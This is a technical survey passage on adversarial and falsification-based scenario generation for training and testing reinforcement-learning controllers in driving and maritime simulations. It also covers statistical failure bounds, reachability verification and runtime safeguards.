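A specification can be used without a search algorithm. In *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary by reinforcement learning and computed its reward from STL formulas. One formula, $\psi$, describes what the controller under test must do. The others, ranked by priority, describe how the adversary must behave.

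The adversary receives nothing until the end of the episode. If the run $s$ satisfies all of the adversary's constraints, the reward is the robustness value of "not $\psi$". Otherwise, the method finds the most important constraint that the adversary broke and counts it together with all the less important ones. If that number is $m$ and $\rho_{\min}$ is the lowest value the method allows, the reward is

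$$R=\begin{cases}\rho(\neg\psi,s) & \text{if the adversary kept all its constraints}\\ m\,\rho_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The published equation has an extra minus sign. Since $\rho_{\min}$ is negative, that sign would turn the penalty for breaking the adversary's most important rule into a bonus. The surrounding text makes the intention clear, but the error shows that an automatically derived reward needs checking too.

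In the cruise-control test, the distance between the two cars' front bumpers must stay at or above 4.7 metres, and the car ahead must keep within a speed range. The adversary gets a reward of −5.3 if the smallest distance is 10 metres, and 0.5 if it is 4.2 metres. If the adversary leaves its permitted speed range, it gets $\rho_{\min}$, say −20, even if it causes a crash.

After training, the adversary caused a violation in about 55 per cent of cruise-control runs. In a lane-change test, it caused collisions in 71 per cent of episodes after 106 training episodes and 76 per cent after 371. The adversary had to be ahead of the other car when it began to merge, because otherwise it could always have caused a sideways crash. As with the ships, the controller's formula was therefore not enough to produce useful scenarios.

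A learned adversary also reacts to the controller, so it may still work after the controller changes. Qin and colleagues tested this in a grid game where the adversary tries to catch an opponent. It succeeded from 68 per cent of the starting positions, compared with about 10 per cent for random adversaries. It was just as successful when the opponent's step size changed, but on a much larger grid it succeeded from only 9 per cent. In adversarial training, such an adversary might carry over from one policy update to the next, whereas FRARL's search starts again each time. Qin and colleagues didn't retrain the controllers, so their results don't show whether training against such an adversary produces safer policies.

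### Giving both sides the same formula

In *STLGame*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) go further by using one formula for both players. The policy maximises the formula's robustness value and the opponent minimises it, so neither needs a separate reward. An earlier study, *Enforcing Signal Temporal Logic Specifications in Multi-Agent Adversarial Environments*, used the same arrangement in games with finitely many states.

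This brings back the zero-sum game and the need for a Nash equilibrium. Yang and colleagues look for one with *fictitious play*, in which each side repeatedly trains a best response $\beta$ to the average of the other side's past policies and adds it to its own average:

$$\pi_{k+1}=\frac{k}{k+1}\,\pi_k+\frac{1}{k+1}\,\beta_{k+1}$$

Each new response is one part of a growing average, so a single extreme response can't replace everything learned before. The method provably converges in two-player zero-sum games if the best responses are good enough. Reinforcement learning has trouble producing such responses when the robustness value arrives only at the end of a run. Yang and colleagues therefore differentiate the formula and use the gradient to adjust the policy. They report that the final policy was almost unexploitable in simulations of cars and drones, meaning neither side could gain much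 by switching to a best response.

They acknowledge that the result may be conservative, because real road users are not all trying to make the policy fail. *A Stackelberg Game Approach for Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis* (2025) addresses this by giving the other agent its own formula, which needn't oppose the controller's. Someone then has to write a second specification, which brings back some of the work of designing a separate reward.

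The newest work on temporal-logic rewards replaces the raw robustness value. Bozkurt and colleagues convert the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks which parts of the rule the run has already met and how much time has passed. This record is included in the learner's state, so the reward no longer depends on past events that the state leaves out. In simulations, their policies satisfied long rules more often than policies trained on robustness values. They trained controllers, but the reward for an adversary that learns to break a rule also depends on past events.

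They also avoid maximising average robustness, because a policy could score well by doing very well in a few runs while failing in many. Similarly, an adversary can score higher with a few severe crashes than with many narrow violations, although the narrow ones may be more useful for training.

### Rewarding scenarios that another policy can solve

A specification describes failure but not whether the policy could have avoided it. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, build this question into the adversary's reward. Their method, PAIRED, trains a second policy, the *antagonist*, alongside the one that matters, the *protagonist*. Both face every scenario $\xi$ that the adversary creates, and the adversary's reward is the difference between their returns, which estimates the protagonist's *regret*:

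$$\text{regret}(\xi)=U_\xi(\text{antagonist})-U_\xi(\text{protagonist})$$

With the braking assistant's reward and no discounting, the regret is 0 in easy traffic, where neither car crashes. It is also 0 with a stationary car one metre ahead, because both crash. If the car ahead brakes at 6.1 m/s² and only the protagonist crashes, the regret is 1. Regret therefore rewards the adversary for finding avoidable crashes, without anyone having to work out a safe distance.

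In maze tasks, an adversary that only minimised the protagonist's reward built mazes whose goal was out of reach. PAIRED produced increasingly complex mazes that could still be solved, and its policies did better in unfamiliar test environments than policies trained in random or purely adversarial environments. However, PAIRED needs three learners, and if the antagonist hasn't yet learned to brake in time, an avoidable crash gets a regret of 0, like an unavoidable one.

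Combining regret with temporal logic by using robustness values as the returns would lose a useful guarantee. Dennis and colleagues prove that minimising the worst regret yields a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that some policy can do this and that the gap between the rewards for success and failure is larger than the spread within either group. The braking reward meets this condition, with 0 for every success and −1 for every failure. Robustness values don't, because their gradual scale, which helps a search find violations, lets a run satisfy or break the rule by a centimetre. An adversary might then choose a harmless scenario in which the antagonist stays 80 metres away and the protagonist 20.

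Later methods keep the idea but generate scenarios differently. According to *TRACED* (2025), ACCEL makes small changes to earlier scenarios with high regret, CENIE also favours novelty, and ADD uses regret to guide a diffusion model. All of them need a good estimate of regret, because computing it exactly is intractable for many complex tasks. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) proposes a new estimate and reports that it consistently improved the methods tested.

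*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead scores each scenario by its *learnability*, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy succeeds. The score is highest when the policy succeeds half the time. The paper cites *No Regrets* (2024) for the finding that two common estimates of regret correlate poorly with learnability.

In the earlier example of random variation during training, the policy avoided the crash at 6.1 m/s² about 23 per cent of the time, so that scenario has a learnability score of 0.18. Braking at 10 m/s² scores almost 0, because the policy nearly always crashes. A falsification search would select the harder braking. Learnability is simpler than regret because it needs no antagonist, but it doesn't distinguish an impossible scenario from one merely too hard for now.

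### Staying close to real traffic

A scenario can be avoidable and still be absurd. A car that brakes fully and accelerates fully every few seconds may expose a weakness that matters little on a real road. Generators based on recorded traffic reduce this problem by changing recorded scenes only slightly or by estimating how likely each behaviour is. One way to include realism in a search is to minimise

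$$\rho(\varphi,\xi)-\lambda\log p(\xi)$$

where $p(\xi)$ is the scenario's probability density in recorded traffic and $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts.

This brings a weight, $\lambda$, back into the adversary's objective. In the earlier braking example, the robustness value was $450/b-75$ when the car ahead braked at $b$. Suppose that $p(b)=e^{-b}$, so that hard braking is rare. The search then selects $b=\sqrt{450/\lambda}$. With $\lambda=5$, $b$ is 9.5 m/s², and our car is almost 28 metres short of the road it needs. With $\lambda=15$, $b$ is 5.5 m/s², and our car stops with about 7 metres to spare. Above $\lambda=12.5$, the search therefore selects a harmless scenario over any crash. A minimum probability would be easier to interpret than a weight, but someone would still have to choose it.

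Of the driving studies discussed earlier, Stoler and colleagues' supports using crash data, although it doesn't isolate the effect of realism from that of the other parts of their method. Müller and colleagues cite maritime studies that build scenarios from ships' position broadcasts, including one that favours risky encounters. They generated random scenarios for their own baseline because critical encounters are rare in the recordings. Their adversary obeys the traffic rules once an encounter has begun, but its accelerations needn't resemble those a real crew would choose.

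The newest direct comparison gives little evidence that a formula produces better training scenarios than a hand-weighted objective. In Zeng and colleagues' 2026 study, the hand-weighted scenarios produced a safer but slightly slower planner when the example responses kept the same following distance. Neither generator searched against the current policy, so the result doesn't settle the question for FRARL.

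### An experiment that would isolate the specification

The driving study changed the adversary's objective and its algorithm together. Other studies provide some of the missing combinations, but on different tasks:

| Adversary | Negated policy reward | Robustness value | Hand-written score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | RARL | Qin and colleagues, fixed controllers only | Kulkarni and colleagues |
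| Search | No example in these studies | FRARL and the maritime method | Earlier ship study, testing only |

Every method in the experiments by Akazaki and colleagues used robustness values, yet success rates differed widely. The algorithm alone can therefore matter a great deal, so it would be wrong to attribute all of FRARL's lead over RARL to the specification.

A fair test would keep the search algorithm, allowed scenarios, number of simulations and policy reward the same, and change only the score that the search minimises. For the braking assistant, the scores could be the policy's return, the smallest gap combined with the lowest speed, and the formula's robustness value. The return should do badly because near misses don't affect it, and the other two should perform almost equally.

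The ship rule would be more informative, because a score based only on the closest distance misses many of its violations. If the formula produced more compliant policies than that score, this would be good evidence that the formula helps with rules about timing and order. The comparison should also include a hand-written score that checks the turn and its deadline, since it might do just as well.

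Training learned adversaries on the same scores would separate the effect of the search from the effect of the scores. Researchers should also record how many hours each score took to write and how often they had to revise it. Neither the driving nor the maritime study measured this effort, although saving design work is the main reason for replacing the reward.

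## What does it prove when the search finds no more violations?

A single counterexample proves that a policy can break its rule. A search without a counterexample proves only that this search didn't find one.

A search can miss violations because it tries only a tiny fraction of the possible scenarios. The maritime search sets up to 160 accelerations. Even if each could take only two values, there would be about $10^{48}$ sequences, and the search tries at most 320. It uses the robustness value to choose which ones to try, but this can steer it away from a violation. Suppose a braking assistant avoids a crash when the car ahead brakes steadily, but crashes when that car brakes, speeds up and brakes again. Harder steady braking lowers the robustness value, so the search may settle on full braking, where the value is small but still positive, and never try the pattern that causes the crash.

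The search also can't try what the engineer left out. If the simulated road is always dry, no scenario contains ice.

Training "until zero violations", as Wang and colleagues describe it, is a stopping rule, and it can end training because a search happened to miss the remaining failures. Suppose the policy has stopped improving, and each search independently has a 20 per cent chance of missing the failures that remain. The chance that training stops within the next ten searches is then $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89 per cent. A longer search with a different algorithm, run on the frozen policy, would be better evidence but still not a proof.

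### What a clean test says about the failure rate

Randomly drawn test scenarios support a more precise statement. If a policy fails in a share $\epsilon$ of scenarios, it passes $N$ independent ones with probability $(1-\epsilon)^N$. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, set this probability equal to a small number $\beta$ and solve for $\epsilon$. The result is an upper bound on the failure rate with confidence $1-\beta$. For 95 per cent confidence,

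$$\epsilon = 1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

Each cruise controller trained with FRARL drove through 28,037 recorded scenarios without a collision, so its bound is 3/28,037, or about 0.011 per cent. Each scenario lasts 20 seconds, so the whole test amounts to 156 hours of driving, and the bound allows an average of one collision every 52 hours. To show that fewer than one scenario in a million ends in a collision, an engineer would need about three million collision-free scenarios.

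Cloete and colleagues also give a version for tests with $k$ failures:

$$\beta=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}$$

FRARL's braking assistants averaged about four collisions each on the same recordings. For a policy with exactly four collisions, the bound is about 0.033 per cent.

These bounds assume independent scenarios, but the recordings come from only six places, and cars in the same queue tend to brake together. If the 28,037 scenarios were equivalent to only a tenth as many independent ones, the cruise controller's bound would rise to 0.11 per cent. Combining the runs of all ten policies doesn't help much, because they drove through the same recordings.

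The bound also applies only to the frozen policy that was tested. After training the policy further, or choosing the best of several policies by their test results, an engineer needs fresh test scenarios. The bound also holds only for the distribution from which the test scenarios were drawn. For example, the maritime policies trained with CMA-ES broke the rule in 3.7 per cent of ordinary scenarios and 13.2 per cent of falsified ones.

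### Getting a rate from adversarial scenarios

The share of crashes among the scenarios a search finds depends mostly on how well it searched, because it picks scenarios that are dangerous. If half of them end in a crash, that doesn't mean the policy would crash in half of ordinary traffic.

*Importance sampling* can recover the ordinary rate by giving each scenario a weight. Let $p(\xi)$ be the probability density of scenario $\xi$ in ordinary traffic, and $q(\xi)$ its density in the distribution used for testing. After $n$ independent draws from $q$, the estimated failure rate is

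$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}_{\text{fail}}(\xi_i)\,\frac{p(\xi_i)}{q(\xi_i)}$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{fail}}$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A scenario that $q$ makes a hundred times more common than it really is therefore counts for a hundredth.

The sluggish policy from the earlier braking example crashes if the car ahead brakes harder than 6 m/s². Suppose ordinary braking follows $p(b)=e^{-b}$ up to 10 m/s², and a tester samples uniformly between 5 and 10, so $q=0.2$. If the draws are 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 9, the last three runs crash, with weights $p(b)/q$ of 0.0075, 0.0028 and 0.0006. Dividing their sum by the four runs gives an estimated crash rate of 0.27 per cent, close to the true rate of 0.24 per cent.

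Those four draws are conveniently spread out. The tester would need about 160 draws from $q$ to get the standard error down to a tenth of the rate, compared with about 41,000 from ordinary traffic.

The method fails without warning if $q$ misses some of the failures. If the tester had drawn only from 7 to 10 m/s², the estimate would have settled near 0.09 per cent, and the data would not have shown that any crashes were missing. A falsification search that has narrowed to one kind of crash has the same problem. Mixing some ordinary scenarios into $q$ protects against it.

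The cross-entropy method suits importance sampling because it already keeps an explicit distribution. The tester would freeze the policy, run the search, and then draw a new sample from the final distribution. The scenarios in the maritime pool can't serve as that sample because each comes from a search that adapted to its own earlier results and stopped at the first violation.

High dimensions also make the estimate harder. If $p$ and $q$ differ by only 5 per cent for each of 160 accelerations, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 2,500, so a few scenarios can dominate the estimate. The tester must also know $p$. This is possible for the ships, because a known random process generates the ordinary scenarios, but for the highway someone would first have to fit a model to the recordings. Neither study reports such an estimate.

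### Covering every allowed scenario

A simulation follows one trajectory, while reachability analysis computes sets that contain every possible trajectory. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, 30 metres apart, and the car ahead may brake at anything from 0 to 10 m/s². If our car holds its speed, the gap after one second lies between 25 and 30 metres. The analysis repeats this calculation over time, replacing the constant speed with the range of commands the neural network could give. If the gap stays above zero in every set, no allowed braking pattern causes a crash.

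The computed sets usually contain impossible states too. After that second, the speed of the car ahead lies between 20 and 30 m/s. A tool that stores gap and speed as two separate ranges also includes a gap of 30 metres at a speed of 20 m/s, which can't happen, because slowing that much would have closed the gap to 25 metres. These errors build up over time, and the sets may eventually include a crash that could never occur. The analysis then can't prove that the policy is safe, even though it is.

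Manganaris and colleagues describe newer tools that reduce these errors by approximating the network with polynomials. The methods still need a highly accurate, deterministic model of the system, and their successes have mostly been on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars. The braking assistant is about that size, so it would be a reasonable candidate for them.

Standard reachability tools check whether a system reaches one region and avoids another. The maritime rule also has deadlines, so it needs more than this check. Manganaris and colleagues describe a 2023 method that extends reachability analysis to STL. It builds a network that maps each initial state to the robustness value of the resulting run, then checks whether any initial state gives a negative value.

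*Model checking* handles a wider range of temporal rules. It models the system as a finite set of states and explores every possible run. But dividing each of the braking assistant's five observations into 100 steps already gives $10^{10}$ states, and the proof applies to the real system only if this coarse model represents it faithfully. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022) uses model checking to verify how well policies withstand false observations, a danger that the driving and maritime searches don't cover.

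Falsification and verification could alternate. Searches would remove the failures that are easy to find, and a verifier would examine the policy once they stop finding any. If it couldn't verify the policy for some range of starting states, the next search could begin there. Manganaris and colleagues describe a similar method from 2019, which approximates a learned policy with a readable program and refines the program whenever verification produces a counterexample. Neither the driving nor the maritime study verified its policies, and the maritime policies still break the rule too often for a proof to be possible.

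### Keeping a bound while the policy changes

Normally a statistical bound is lost as soon as training resumes. Cloete and colleagues' method, Safe Policy Ratio, preserves a weaker one. It starts from a base policy whose violation rate is at most $\epsilon_{\text{base}}$, and limits how far a new policy may depart from it. In every state, the new policy may make an action at most $\alpha$ times as likely as the base policy does. Over an episode of $T$ steps, no trajectory can then become more than $\alpha^T$ times as likely, so

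$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}\le\epsilon_{\text{base}}\,\alpha^T$$

A small optimisation at each step moves the new policy's action probabilities back inside the limit, and a modified PPO trains the policy with this correction in place.

Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching a hazard, in short episodes of 21 steps. From about 10,000 runs, they calculated a bound of 0.9 per cent for the base policy. With $\alpha=1.12$ the bound rose to about 10 per cent, and the robot reached the goal 2.1 per cent sooner. At about $\alpha=1.25$ the bound reached 100 per cent, which made it useless. Bounds calculated from test runs of the new policies stayed near 2.5 per cent over the same range, so the guarantee is far looser than the robot's behaviour warrants.

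Longer episodes make this worse. For the bound to no more than double, $\alpha$ can be at most 1.009 for the 80 steps of a maritime scenario and 1.0014 for the 500 steps of a driving scenario. PPO's usual clipping allows an action's probability to increase by 20 per cent in a single update.

One could in principle apply the limit while training on falsified scenarios. The bound would still apply to ordinary traffic, because it depends on how much the policy changes and not on which scenarios changed it. Cloete and colleagues didn't try this. With limits this tight, it seems more practical to finish training, freeze the policy and calculate a new bound from a fresh test.

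### Checking each action before it happens

A *runtime safeguard* checks a policy's actions while the policy runs, without changing the policy itself. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) distinguishes three kinds. *Action replacement* substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one, *action projection* picks the safe action closest to the policy's choice, and *action masking* lets the policy choose only among safe actions.

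In each case the check must look beyond the next step, since an action is safe only if a safe continuation exists. The safe distance from the driving study illustrates this. Both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 10 metres apart, and the policy's command is to hold speed for the next 0.04 seconds. The car ahead could slow to 29.6 m/s in that time, which would raise the safe distance to 10.2 metres. The gap would be just under 10 metres, so the safeguard rejects the command and brakes fully. If the car ahead does brake, the controlled car now also slows to 29.6 m/s, so the gap stays at 10 metres and the safe distance is only 8.9 metres.

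In experiments on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues found that all three kinds kept the system safe. Replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, and a penalty for triggering the safeguard improved training further. The guarantee requires a model that covers everything the real system and its surroundings might do.

Krasowski and Althoff's ship policy is an example of masking, since it can choose only those of its 49 actions that have been checked. When the ship must give way, the safeguard searches through sequences of turns and accelerations and permits only those it has verified against the rule. When the ship must stand on, it can only hold its course and speed. If a collision becomes imminent, an emergency controller takes over.

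The table compares policies trained with the safeguard to policies given it only after training. The results are averages over ten seeds in constructed critical encounters.

| Training | Safeguard in the test | Goal reached | Collisions | Rule violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No traffic-rule reward | No | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| No traffic-rule reward | Yes | 44.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-rule reward | No | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
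| Traffic-rule reward | Yes | 47.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-rule reward and safeguard | Yes | 86.3% | 0 | 0 |

Adding the safeguard after training lowered the arrival rate by more than 40 percentage points. Krasowski and Althoff think this happened because the safeguard led the policies into states that were rare in training. In 49 less critical encounters taken from real traffic data, the rate fell by only 2 to 5 points.

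The proof covers compliance with the rules, but not the absence of collisions. No vessel collided in 49 runs, which is compatible with a collision rate of up to 6 per cent. The proof also assumes that there are only two vessels, that the other vessel is observed exactly, and that it can't exceed 10 m/s or accelerate faster than 0.045 m/s². Vessels in the maritime falsification study can reach 15 m/s and accelerate at 0.12 m/s², so the safeguard would need new limits to be used there.

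Müller and colleagues suggest adding a safeguard to their policies but haven't tried it. Their policies choose from a continuous range of actions, which makes the safe ones harder to identify, and they would need a fallback controller with its own proof. Training with the safeguard on should avoid much of the loss in the table. The search would then need a different target, because a working safeguard prevents the violations it looks for. It could look for scenarios in which the safeguard intervenes most often or the vessel never arrives. Any violation it still found would indicate an error in the safeguard or its assumptions.

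### From the simulator to a real vehicle

All these results apply only to simulated systems. The simulated ship has a position, a heading, a speed and a turning rate, and it always moves in the direction it points, whereas a real ship drifts sideways in wind and current. The driving simulator is just as simplified. Three million simulations without a violation would give a very tight bound on how often the controller fails in the simulator, but they would not show whether it is safe in a car whose brakes respond more slowly than the simulated ones.

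One remedy is to measure the difference between simulation and reality and leave a margin for it. Suppose track tests show that the real gap never differs from the simulated one by more than a metre. The search could then look for robustness values below 1 metre instead of below zero, so that training also covers scenarios the policy passes too narrowly. A verifier or safeguard can include the same error in its sets. In both cases the guarantee depends on whether the measurements included the largest difference.

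Searching directly on a real ship is hardly possible, because 320 runs of 20 minutes each would take 107 hours for a single training scenario. It would be more realistic to search in simulation and replay a few of the worst scenarios at sea, with a simulated vessel in place of the other ship.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Müller and colleagues report such a test, and Krasowski and Althoff leave real-world tests of their safeguard to future work. The 49 encounters came from real ships off the US coast, but a simulated vessel replaced one ship in each.

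Related techniques have been used on real hardware. Manganaris and colleagues list a reachability method that helped a robot navigate safely around people, and monitors that detect errors in robot arms while they work. Krasowski and Althoff mention real-world experiments with two other vessels, but that controller computed its course by repeated optimisation, not with a learned policy.
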